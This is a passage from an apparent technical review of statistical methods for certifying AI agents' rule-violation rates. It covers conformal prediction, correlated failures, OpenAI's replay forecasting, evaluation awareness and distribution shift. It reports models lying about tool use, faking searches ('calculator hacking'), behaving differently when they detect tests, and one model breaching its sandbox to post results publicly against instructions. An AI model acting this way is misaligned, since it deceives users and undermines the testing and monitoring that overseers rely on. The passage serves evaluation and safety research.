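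With a finite pool, the developer also has to specify which requests the limit covers. If the developer tests 300 of the 1,000 requests and finds no bad ones, the pool could still contain eight, because a test of that size would miss all eight 5.7% of the time. It would miss nine only 4% of the time, so the 95% limit is eight. That is 0.8% of the pool, which is below the binomial limit of 0.994%. But all eight would be among the 700 untested requests and make up 1.14% of them, so the binomial limit would be slightly too optimistic for those requests.

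These discrepancies become small when the deployment is much larger than the test. *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) proves that the first k outcomes of an exchangeable sequence of length n are close to a mixture of i.i.d. sequences when k is small compared with n. For outcomes of 0 or 1, the total variation distance to the nearest mixture is at most 2k/n. (The published bound is twice as large because the paper measures distance on a scale from 0 to 2.) If the tests are the first 300 of a million exchangeable uses, the distance is at most 0.0006. If they are the first 300 of only 1,000, the bound is 0.6, which is too large to be useful.

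As Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024) explain in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, the proof compares two ways of sampling. Suppose K of the n outcomes are violations. By exchangeability, every arrangement is equally likely, so the first k outcomes are a random draw without replacement from the pool of n. If each item were put back after being drawn, the outcomes would be i.i.d. with rate K/n. The two procedures give nearly the same results when the draw is a small part of the pool. *Online Learning in the Random Order Model* (2025) gives a lower bound on the difference for a pool split evenly between two types of item. This lower bound grows roughly in proportion to the fraction sampled, so the 2k/n bound cannot be improved much.

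When each outcome can take an unlimited number of values, such as an amount of money, the bound becomes k(k − 1)/(2n), which is 0.045 for 300 tests out of a million uses. The theorem justifies treating a large deployment as a mixture, especially when testers record only whether a violation occurred. But it does not restrict which mixture, so it could still be the one with the faulty shops.

### Ranking a new use against the tests

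Conformal prediction, a family of methods for attaching error limits to predictions, relies on exchangeability but does not require a latent rate, so it also works in finite pools. It first gives every use a numerical score. For the customer-service agent, the score could be the amount refunded beyond what the rules allow.

Take n tests and one later use, all exchangeable. Each of the n + 1 scores is equally likely to be larger than all the others. At most one of them can be, so these n + 1 equal probabilities add up to at most 1. The later score therefore exceeds every test score with probability at most

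1/(n + 1)

With 300 tests this is 1/301, or 0.33%. The same reasoning applies to other ranks. Hult and colleagues show that a new score exceeds the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest test score with probability at most α, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 300 tests and α = 5%, that is the 286th smallest score.

If the scores are 0 and 1, the argument caps the probability of getting 300 clean tests followed by a violation at about 0.33%. Once the 300 tests have come back clean, the probability that the next use is a violation can be much higher. Suppose a pool contains 301 requests, exactly one of them bad, and the developer tests 300 at random. The probability that all 300 are clean and the next use is a violation is 1/301. But if all 300 are clean, the remaining request must be the bad one, so the next use is certain to be a violation.

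The 1/301 figure is a marginal guarantee. It averages over all the test samples the developer might have drawn, and 300 of every 301 of those samples contain the bad request. A developer with a clean sample wants a sample-conditional guarantee, which holds with a stated confidence for the sample actually drawn.

Let q be the probability that a new score exceeds the largest of the n scores already drawn. It varies between samples because some include a very high score, which makes q small, and others do not. If the scores are i.i.d. with no ties, q is larger than t only when all n scores fall below the top fraction t of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − t)ⁿ. This means q follows a Beta(1, n) distribution. Its mean is 1/(n + 1), the marginal figure. Its 95% limit for n = 300 is 0.994%, the same as for 300 clean tests, because the calculation is the same. The developer can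 therefore say that q is 0.33% on average over samples, or that it is at most 0.994% for the sample in hand, with 95% confidence.

When the threshold is set at another rank, the rate at which new scores exceed it also follows a Beta distribution. If the threshold is the 286th smallest of 300 scores, that rate averages 5% across calibration samples, and it is at most about 7% for 95% of them. To get a guarantee for the particular sample they have, a developer can aim for a lower average. SSBC's *Theory and Deployment Guide*, the manual for a software package that makes this correction, gives an example with a permitted error rate of 10%. The package lowers the target to 6.45% for a class with 92 calibration examples and to 8.69% for one with 908.

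The guide lists exchangeability as the method's only assumption. That is enough for an infinite sequence but not for a small pool. In an infinite sequence, the scores are i.i.d. given the latent distribution, so the guarantee covers that distribution.

The marginal guarantee also fails if deployment is in a new setting. If the developer tests in one shop and the next use comes from another, the chance of 300 clean tests followed by a violation is 0.8 × 0.02, or 1.6%, nearly five times the supposed maximum of 1/301.

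### Two certificates from 80 histories

*Pricing the Risk of Runtime Compression* (Wei and Liu, 2026) shows how far apart these guarantees can be on real data from language-model servers. While a model processes text, the server stores intermediate results for the text so far. Compressing them saves memory but slightly changes the model's probabilities for the next piece of text. Wei and Liu measured this change as a total variation distance. The compression rounds randomly, so the distance varies from run to run even when the preceding text, which they call the history, stays the same.

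The first test used a single history. Over 160 runs, the average distance was 0.000016, with a 99% confidence upper bound of 0.0552 on the true average. The next test used 80 histories with 40 runs each. Their averages ranged from about 0.000002 to 0.26, a factor of more than 130,000, and the original history was near the least sensitive end of that range. More runs on that history could have tightened its bound but could not have shown what would happen with other text.

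Wei and Liu drew the 80 histories at random, without replacement, from a pool of 148. An earlier attempt had used histories of increasing length, which are not exchangeable. They used 64 histories to set a threshold for the average distance and held back 16 to test it. All 16 passed, so the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate at 99% confidence is 1 − 0.01^(1/16), or 0.2501, which means that up to a quarter of further histories could fail.

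They then applied the rank argument to the same data. A new history's score exceeds the largest of the 64 calibration scores with probability at most 1/65. Each score is an upper estimate of a history's true average and has a 1% chance of being too low. The new history's true average therefore exceeds the largest calibration score with probability at most 1/65 + 0.01, or about 0.0254.

This figure is not directly comparable with 0.2501, although it looks ten times better. The rank argument gives an average over all the calibration samples that Wei and Liu might have drawn, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound applies with 99% confidence to the sample they did draw.

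For a fair comparison, Wei and Liu calculated a sample-conditional version of the rank bound. If eight or more of the 148 histories had scores above the calibration maximum, all 64 draws must have missed them, which has a probability of about 0.9%. So with 99% confidence, there are at most seven. All seven would be among the 84 histories outside the calibration sample, so the rate is at most 7/84, or 0.0833. Adding the 1% for the new history's own score gives 0.0933.

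| Method | Limit on the failure rate | What the limit covers |
|---|---|---|
| Counting failures among 16 held-out histories | 25.0% | The calibration sample drawn, with 99% confidence |
| Rank argument | 2.5% | The average over calibration samples |
| Rank argument, adjusted for the finite pool | 9.3% | The calibration sample drawn, with 99% confidence |

The fair comparison is therefore between 25.0% and 9.3%. The rank method does better mainly because it gets evidence from all 64 calibration histories, while the counting method gets it only from the 16 held back. Because the pool is finite, the Beta formula for i.i.d. scores would have given too low a figure for the remaining histories, 6.9% instead of 8.3% before the extra 1%.

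An operator who recalibrates often and cares about the long-run average can use the 2.5% figure, but one who calibrates once and issues a certificate needs 9.3%.

Neither figure applies to live traffic, because the pool consisted of 148 excerpts cut from a few base texts. Wei and Liu acknowledge that only exchangeable sampling from real traffic would fix this. The held-out test was also weak, since the rank argument implied at most 0.25 expected failures in 16. The threshold is loose too, allowing an average distance of up to 0.41, which would be a drastic change in the model's output.

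### Two agents built on one model

Hidden causes can also link the parts of a single system. Developers often estimate the reliability of a multi-agent system by multiplying the reliabilities of its agents, which is correct only if the agents fail independently. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* tested this assumption in an experiment with 18,000 missions and preregistered its hypotheses and analysis. In each mission, one agent worked on a retail or financial task and then handed it to a second. Fixed code, rather than a language model, scored both agents.

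In 6,000 of the missions, both agents ran on the same model, Mistral Small 24B. The first failed on 39.4% of missions and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, compared with the 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. At least one agent failed on 2,418 missions, and both failed on 2,177 of these, or 90.0%.

Multiplying the agents' individual rates underestimates reliability when the system needs both agents to succeed, and overestimates it when one agent is a backup for the other. If both must succeed, multiplication gives a reliability of 38.1%, while the observed figure was 59.7%, because failures that coincide affect fewer missions than failures that are spread out. If the second agent is a backup and the system fails only when both do, multiplication gives a failure rate of 14.6% instead of 36.3%. The backup would have reduced failures only from 39.4% to 36.3%.

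The second error is more dangerous, because people add backups and reviewers to make failures rarer. The paper points out that an agent reviewing another's work is often the same model with a different prompt. Similarly, if a language model that grades safety tests runs on the same model as the agent under test, it may miss the violations that the agent is most likely to commit.

Some of the overlap could come from the handoff, since a bad result from the first agent makes the second agent's job harder. But the experiment also included smaller trials in which agents worked on the same mission without seeing each other's output. In one of these, two agents running the same model still both failed on 83% to 85% of the missions where at least one failed.

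Using a different model for the second agent reduced the association between the agents' failures but did not remove it. With a smaller Mistral model, both agents failed on 73.6% of the missions where at least one failed, and with a Google model, on 79.5%. The lower figure for the smaller Mistral model is misleading because that model failed more often on its own. On a measure that does not depend on how often each agent fails, the two replacements did not differ significantly. The paper reports that its prediction of a further benefit from changing vendor failed. Unrelated models probably still had many failures in common because some missions are hard for any model. Each replacement also differed from the original in both ability and origin, so the experiment cannot completely separate the two effects.

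The multiplied figure is difficult to repair afterwards. A bound that allows any kind of dependence is often useless. For example, four agents that each succeed 75% of the time might never all succeed on the same mission, so the guaranteed reliability is zero. Fitting a statistical model of the dependence can be worse. In one simulation, the true pattern differed from the fitted one in a way that could not be detected from the rates for single agents and pairs. A nominal 95% bound was correct in 36% of runs with 250 missions but only 1% of runs with 2,000, because more data narrowed the interval around the wrong value.

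The simplest solution is to run the whole system, score each mission once and apply the binomial bound to those scores. The bound holds however the agents depend on each other, as long as the missions are i.i.d. When nobody has run the complete system, the paper uses data on how often groups of agents succeed together to calculate the lowest reliability consistent with that data. For four agents on one model, this minimum was 24.6% using data on pairs and 41.2% after adding data on triples. The observed reliability was 53.3%.

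The paper also checked whether the missions were independent and found little correlation between successive outcomes, at most 0.055. But the whole experiment ran in about four hours on a single day. The check would not have revealed a cause that affected every mission that day, just as tests in a single shop cannot reveal the date problem.

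## Replayed conversations that forecast a chatbot's misbehaviour

Real requests make better test inputs than invented ones, so OpenAI takes recent conversations that users had with its current model, removes the last reply from each and has the next model write a new one. The share of new replies that break a rule is its forecast of the violation rate after release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes this method, called deployment simulation, and compares its forecasts with the rates later observed. The comparison shows how far apart the two rates can be, whereas the binomial bound assumes that they are equal.

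### How the replay works

The researchers draw user messages at random from the current model's traffic. They keep each conversation only up to and including the sampled message, and call this part the prefix. The candidate model answers the message, and a language model with a fixed grading prompt checks the answer for each kind of violation. After release, the same graders score real conversations with the new model, so a grader that misses a constant share of violations lowers the predicted and observed rates by the same proportion. The method regenerates only one reply per conversation, and in preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

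The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before they answer. The conversations came only from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, temporary chats, coding agents, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with file attachments. A certificate based on these data would therefore cover only part of what people do with the models.

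The graders looked for 20 kinds of violation. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as harassment, and the other nine were mostly signs of misalignment, such as inventing a tool's results. All were rare, with rates in live use of GPT-5.4 ranging from 2.2 to 322 per 100,000 replies.

The strictest test was on GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The analyses of earlier models were retrospective.

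### Forecasts and outcomes

Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler methods. One uses OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test set of real conversations that had made earlier models misbehave. The set covers nine kinds of forbidden content. The other method assumes each kind of violation will be as common with the new model as with the previous one.

In the headline result, replay correctly predicted whether the rate of a forbidden-content category would rise or fall in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where it changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. Challenging Prompts was right in 7 (54%). Three of its six misses were for extremism, where the test set drew no unsafe replies from any model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Across all tracked categories with changes this large, replay was right 84%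 of the time.

These figures leave out small changes, and nobody knows before release which changes will be small. Across all 27 changes in the forbidden-content categories, replay was right 20 times (74%) and Challenging Prompts 16 times (59%). A developer deciding whether to release a model should expect replay's accuracy to be closer to 74% than 92%.

Forecasting the rate is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 6.7 or 15. It puts the largest errors at roughly a factor of ten, but the paper's worst GPT-5.4 forecast was too low by a factor of 21. That forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched.

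The table shows five of the 20 forecasts, as violations per 100,000 replies:

| Violation | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast by replay | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

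Replay gave clear warning that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it also forecast that GPT-5.4 would fabricate facts and hack the calculator far less often than GPT-5.2, and both rates rose. The nine largest errors among the 20 forecasts were all underestimates, which are dangerous in a safety claim because they make a model look safer than it is.

Reusing GPT-5.2's rates did about as well overall as replay. Replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories, and the preregistered test found no evidence that it was more accurate (p = 0.66). Calculated from the paper's published rates, the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both methods. The worst error was a factor of about five for reusing the old rates and 21 for replay. Replay was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9.

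Even so, replay is more useful for a release decision than always predicting no change, which can't identify a worse model in advance. Replay was also more accurate than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates after seeing the outcomes.

### Where the error comes from

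To find out why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. This gives three rates for each violation:

- f, the forecast, from GPT-5.4 replayed on GPT-5.2's conversations
- s, from GPT-5.4 replayed on its own conversations
- a, the rate observed in live use of GPT-5.4

The forecast is off by the ratio f/a, which splits into two factors:

f/a = (f/s) × (s/a)

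Only the conversations differ between f and s, since both use the same model and replay software. In s/a, the model and the source of the conversations are the same, so apart from noise the ratio differs from 1 only if the replay environment is unlike production. The two factors can partly cancel. If the environment halves the measured rate and the older conversations raise it by half, the forecast is only 25% too low.

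The environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues estimate that with a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for calculator hacking the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. They suspect that the main cause was replay software that sampled replies differently from the live service, and say they have since fixed this. If they are right about the cause, a certificate based on those replays would have covered a different system from the one deployed.

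The f/s factor reflects a change in the inputs, which violates the assumption that test and deployment inputs have the same distribution. The inputs change partly because GPT-5.2 wrote the earlier replies in each prefix, so GPT-5.4 has to continue conversations it might have handled differently from the start. They also change because users' requests vary with the season, the news and the product itself. The split can't separate these two causes. Formal bounds on the effect of such a shift exist, but here the researchers could measure it.

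Changes in traffic can matter even when the model's name stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly violation rates and found that the rate for a typical category varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models. For the categories that varied most, the change between models was larger. OpenAI also updated its system prompts during these periods, so the variation did not come from users alone. The researchers had sampled conversations from long periods and concluded that the most recent ones would probably have worked better.

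Sampling noise affects all three rates, even when every assumption holds. The extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 corresponds to only two or three cases in 200,000 replies, and OpenAI says that its experiments could not measure violations rarer than one in 200,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, shows how to tell noise from real error. If replay finds k₁ violations, live use finds k₂, and the true rates are equal, then about 90% of the time the measured rates differ by a factor of at most

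exp(1.645 × √(1/k₁ + 1/k₂))

With 20 violations in each sample, this factor is 1.7, so when violations are rare, a median error of 1.5 may be mostly noise. OpenAI applied the check to replays of GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error for forbidden content was a factor of 1.2, mostly consistent with noise. For misaligned behavior it was 1.5, and several errors were probably too large to be noise.

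### Why the forecasts are not bounds

A binomial bound allows only for sampling noise. If a developer had treated the replays as 200,000 independent tests and computed a 95% upper limit for each of the 20 categories, about eight of the limits would have been below the rate later observed, whereas 95% confidence allows for an average of one. For calculator hacking, the observed rate was nine times the limit of about 3.9 per 100,000, and a larger sample would not have helped.

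The developer could instead base a bound on the method's past errors. The study has 60 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, but forecasts for the same release share software and traffic, so they need grouping, as with near-copies of a test template. This leaves three groups, one per release. By the rank argument, the worst error in the next release exceeds the worst so far with probability at most 1/4, and even this bound assumes that the releases are exchangeable.

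They probably aren't, because OpenAI keeps changing the method. According to the GPT-5.6 card, changes to the replay software made it infeasible to check the earlier GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly. GPT-5.4 is therefore still the only release in these studies with both blind forecasts and known outcomes, and those outcomes cover two weeks, beginning a week after release. The evidence supports only the claim that replay usually came within a factor of two or three, and occasionally missed badly, for ordinary ChatGPT conversations over a few releases by one company.

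For GPT-5.6, OpenAI compared a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, which removes any error that affects both equally. The harassment forecasts show why this helps. Replay forecasts were far too low for both GPT-5.2 (37.6 per 100,000) and GPT-5.4 (36.5), but their ratio correctly suggested little change, and the observed rate rose by only 13%. This method forecasts only the change, so the developer still needs a live measurement of the old model to estimate how common the violation will be.

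Replay can also reveal violations that nobody thought to look for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated audit of replayed conversations would have caught it before release, even though the older model whose conversations they replayed had not behaved this way. For GPT-5.4, they audited about 700,000 live conversations and found no new kind of violation. A violation with a rate of 0.00286% would be expected to occur 20 times in that sample, with a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. For up to ten new kinds at that rate, the chance that any of them would occur fewer than ten times is at most 5%.

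With 95% confidence, no new kind of misalignment had a rate above about 0.003%, assuming the audit finds any kind that occurs at least ten times. The main evidence for this assumption is that the audit found calculator hacking, which was fairly common. The bound is based on conversations from after release, so it could not have informed the decision to release the model.

### Using somebody else's conversations

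Because outside auditors don't have OpenAI's logs, Williams and colleagues repeated the experiment with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing what they wrote. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models.

Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The extra error comes from sampling a substitute population, and it is surprisingly small for data that old. But WildChat was much less reliable for comparing models. Its forecasts correctly identified which of two models would have the lower violation rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

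Forecast errors also differ widely between violations, which the average doesn't show. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that 95% of the WildChat forecasts for a slightly larger set of models were within about a factor of 11 of the observed rate. For the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the others. That figure is probably due largely to a few extreme cases, but larger errors make sense for these categories because the sampled conversations contain little evidence about tools or long tasks. About two thirds of the conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

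An auditor outside the company usually can't read the model's private reasoning either. When Williams and colleagues hid it from the graders, the average error for misaligned behavior rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### Tests that look like tests

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better, test and deployment outcomes have different distributions, even when the mix of request topics is identical.

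Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 0.1% of uses that look like tests and 2% of all others. It has a 74% chance of getting through 300 obvious tests without a violation. If it does, the developer would certify a rate below 1%. In real use, where perhaps 5% of requests look like tests, the rate is about 1.9%. With 300 replayed requests that look like tests as often as real ones do, the chance of seeing no violations would be only 0.3%.

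Williams and colleagues measured how easily different tests can be recognized as tests. They gave separate copies of GPT-5.2 transcripts of the model's replies in live use, in replay and in traditional test suites, and asked whether each came from a test. The copies flagged 5.4% of live conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replayed ones. They flagged 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from the traditional suites, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. The live conversations they wrongly flagged were mostly from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

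The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for passages about how somebody might grade or monitor it. These appeared in 0.12% of live conversations but in 62% to 76% of transcripts from the two groups of alignment tests. The rate in replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the live rate.

This is good evidence that replay removes the most obvious difference between tests and live use. It doesn't show that the model behaves the same way in both, because the transcripts might differ in ways the copies failed to detect.

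The close match also may not hold for newer models or other kinds of work. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks for its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so its lower rate may partly reflect differences between models rather than anything unrealistic about the replay.

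In this replay, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misaligned behavior in 34 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 73. After OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed evaluation awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the exclusion removes only tasks where a model put its awareness into words, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than earlier models' reasoning did about theirs. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found verbalized awareness in 41.1% of its own test samples at one high reasoning setting. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about its alignment, given this awareness and the short testing period.

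Behavior that changes only after approval defeats any pre-release sample, however realistic the inputs.

### Tools and long tasks

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat. An agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result can depend on files and websites that have since changed. Developers can't just connect an unreleased model to the live systems, because it might cause the harm they are trying to forecast.

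OpenAI's solution is to have another language model imitate the tools. Williams and colleagues tested this on about 120,000 runs of a coding agent used by OpenAI employees. They gave the imitating model the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A judge then saw a real run and a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated run 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitating model worked without these resources, the judge picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time.

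For GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the judge picked the simulated run about 42% of the time. OpenAI used a newer model as the judge in those tests, so the imitation may have become worse or the judge better. Even a convincing simulated run may not produce the right violation rate. For GPT-5.4, OpenAI found that the simulated rates were just about within the error bars of those in real use. It says that replays of employees' work mainly indicate internal risk, because outside customers use the agents differently.

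Long tasks create a further difficulty because a violation may consist of many steps that each look acceptable. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. When employees used it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed. In one case, its instructions were to post results only to the company's internal chat. Earlier models had given up in the same position, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted the results on a public website.

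OpenAI does not say whether deployment simulation was among the tests that missed these failures. But a replay that regenerates one short reply could not have shown a model persisting for an hour, and neither could old conversations with models that stop at the first obstacle.

OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents and added a monitor that follows the whole run and can interrupt it. It then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be minor. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards. Because OpenAI chose the replayed environments for their known failures, the results cannot give a violation rate for ordinary use.

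## Certificates carried to new conditions

Suppose one in ten requests to a customer-service agent is hard, perhaps because it involves two orders. The agent breaks its rules in 5% of hard requests and never in routine ones, so its violation rate is 0.5%. The developer tests it on 300 requests in the same proportions, 30 hard and 270 routine. There is a 21% chance that the agent breaks no rules in the test. If so, the developer correctly certifies a violation rate below 1%.

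The company then puts answers to routine questions on a help page, so hard requests grow to half of the agent's traffic. The violation rate rises to 2.5%, although the agent is unchanged and handles each kind of request as before. The certificate became false when the share of hard requests passed 20%.

The 300 old tests still contain some information about the new traffic. How much the developer can conclude from them depends on what else the developer knows about the change.

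### Adding the distance

The simplest bound needs only the total variation distance d between the old and new distributions of uses. By definition, no event's probability differs by more than d between the two, and a violation is one such event. So

new violation rate ≤ old violation rate + d

Hard requests rose from 10% to 50% of traffic, so d is 0.4. The tests bound the old rate at 0.994%, so the new rate is at most about 41%, with the same 95% confidence.

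That bound is correct but far above the actual 2.5%. It holds for any agent, including one that fails every request of the kind that became common and none of the kind that became rare. In this example, the failure rates for the two kinds differ by only 5 percentage points, so the overall rate rose by 0.4 × 5, or 2 points. The bound is especially unhelpful for rare violations because the distance is added to the old limit. If that limit is 0.1%, a distance of just 0.01 raises it to 1.1%.

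The developer also has to know how large the distance could be. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same inequality to software that looks for AI-written text. It notes that the inequality holds even when the distance is unknown, but that a numerical certificate needs a justified upper limit on the distance, which a small deployment sample doesn't supply without further assumptions. Users word nearly every request differently, so two samples of requests hardly overlap even when they come from the same distribution.

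A developer can avoid this problem by sorting requests into a few groups and comparing the groups' shares, as in the example. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) proves when this works. If an agent's expected score is the same for every task in a group, the distance between the two sets of shares limits the change in its average score. If expected scores within a group can differ by up to ζ, the limit grows by ζ. For example, if the agent fails some kinds of hard request 20% of the time and never fails others, ζ is 0.2 and the bound rises from 41% to 61%.

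Adding a distance doesn't strengthen the original guarantee. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), a paper on language models that decline to answer some problems, points out that a guarantee holding on average over calibration sets still holds only on average after the distance is added. The binomial bound is sample-conditional, so the 41% figure is too.

### Reweighting the tests

The developer can do much better by computing a limit for each group and combining the limits in the new proportions. Splitting the 5% error equally between the groups gives each limit 97.5% confidence.

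| Requests | Clean tests | Limit on violation rate | New share of traffic | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 30 | 11.6% | 50% | 5.8% |
| Routine | 270 | 1.36% | 50% | 0.7% |

The new violation rate is at most about 6.5%. A developer who decides in advance to claim a limit only if all 300 tests are clean can lower this bound to 4.75%. Agents that fail only on hard requests have the best chance of passing despite a high violation rate in the new traffic. Such an agent that fails 9.5% of hard requests would pass all 30 hard tests only 5% of the time, and its violation rate in the new traffic would be 4.75%.

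Neither figure supports a claim that the rate is below 1%, because 30 hard tests are too few to show a rate that low. With separate limits for the two groups, supporting that claim would take 368 tests without a failure in each group.

Reweighting requires knowing the new shares of hard and routine requests. If people sort 400 logged requests and find that 200 are hard, the true share of hard requests could be as high as about 55%, which raises the 6.5% limit only to 7.0%. Finer differences between requests are harder to handle. The general method weights each test by a likelihood ratio, which is how common its input is in the new traffic relative to the old. In the example, the ratio is 5 for a hard request and 0.56 for a routine one. For free text, somebody has to estimate the ratio. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that correct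 coverage depends on knowing the ratio or approximating it well, and that the method can lose its guarantee even when nothing has changed.

Correia and Louizos (2025), in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, describe a way to choose weights using unlabelled deployment inputs. It is designed for classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels; an agent that writes free-form answers has no such list. The right label for a new input is unknown, but its score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of the labels on the list. From these extremes they derive a limit on the average loss of coverage, then choose the weights that minimize it. This limit can be loose. Their alternative version often works well but relies on a relationship that they observed in most cases and cannot guarantee.

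Each group also needs enough tests. If only three of the 300 tests had been hard, the limit for hard requests would be 71%, and for a group with no tests it is 100%. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculated how many tests it takes to certify groups separately. In their example, the certified limit is a 10% error rate and the true rate is 5%. For an 80% chance of earning the certificate at 95% confidence, one group needs 179 tests. With fifty groups certified together, each needs 450. If the true rate is 9%, close to the limit, each needs 13,407. A developer who divides the traffic finely to be ready for any new mix may therefore be unable to certify most of it.

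Finally, the agent must behave within each group as it did in the test. Suppose the hard requests in the test involved two orders, while most of the new ones concern a warranty that didn't exist at the time. The 11.6% limit then doesn't apply to them, and reweighting can't fix this because the old tests contain no warranty requests.

### Giving recent uses more weight

When conditions change slowly and people keep scoring live uses, the developer can give recent results more weight. Barber and colleagues provide a guarantee for this approach. They use conformal prediction to set a threshold that the next score should exceed with probability at most α. Coverage is the probability that the score is at or below the threshold, and the coverage gap is how far coverage falls below 1 − α.

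The developer gives each earlier use i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data. Let Z be the whole sequence, including the next use, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence with the next use and use i swapped. The theorem is

coverage gap ≤ Σ wᵢ × TV(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where TV is the total variation distance. If the uses are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing, every distance is zero and there is no gap. If they are independent but follow different distributions, each distance is at most twice the distance between the distributions of the two swapped uses. Barber and colleagues also prove a stronger version that compares only the scores, so a change in customers' wording costs nothing if it leaves the scores alone.

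The theorem doesn't help with a sudden change right after a test. In the opening example, all 300 tests come from the old mix, and the formula allows a gap of up to 64 percentage points, which is worse than the 40 from simply adding the distance. It becomes useful when new scores keep arriving. Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor ρ with each step into the past. If the distribution moves by at most ε per use, the gap is at most

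2ε / (1 − ρ)

Suppose hard requests rise steadily from 10% to 50% over 4,000 uses, so ε is 0.0001. With ρ = 0.99, a use from 100 steps ago counts 37% as much as a current one, and a use from 500 steps ago counts less than 1% as much. The gap is at most 2 percentage points.

However, discounting old uses leaves less evidence. With ρ = 0.99, the weights add up to about 99, so α can't go below about 1% without making the threshold infinite. At that ρ, the guaranteed limit on the next use is about 3% at best, and adjusting ρ lowers it only to about 2.8%. For the limit to reach 1%, the same change in traffic would have to be spread over about 32,000 uses. Even then, it would be only a marginal guarantee.

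Right after an abrupt change there is no guarantee, and the developer has to wait for one to return. If the change happened k uses ago and conditions have been stable since, the gap is at most ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.99, this is 37 percentage points after 100 uses, 5 after 300 and 1 after 459.

Barber and colleagues tested the method with a coverage target of 90%. In simulations with two abrupt changes, weighting raised average coverage from 83.5% to 88.4%, and with gradual drift, from 83.8% to 88.8%. When they predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states in the 1990s, weighting raised coverage from 85.2% to 89.0%. The unweighted method reached 89.9% when they shuffled the electricity data to make it exchangeable, so the change over time had caused the loss. These are averages, and in the simulations the unweighted method's coverage dropped steeply just after each abrupt change.

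No method can guarantee coverage for a new case that is nothing like the earlier data without further assumptions. It remains an open question whether anyone can tell from the data itself that the gap is small.

### Unseen machines and image generators

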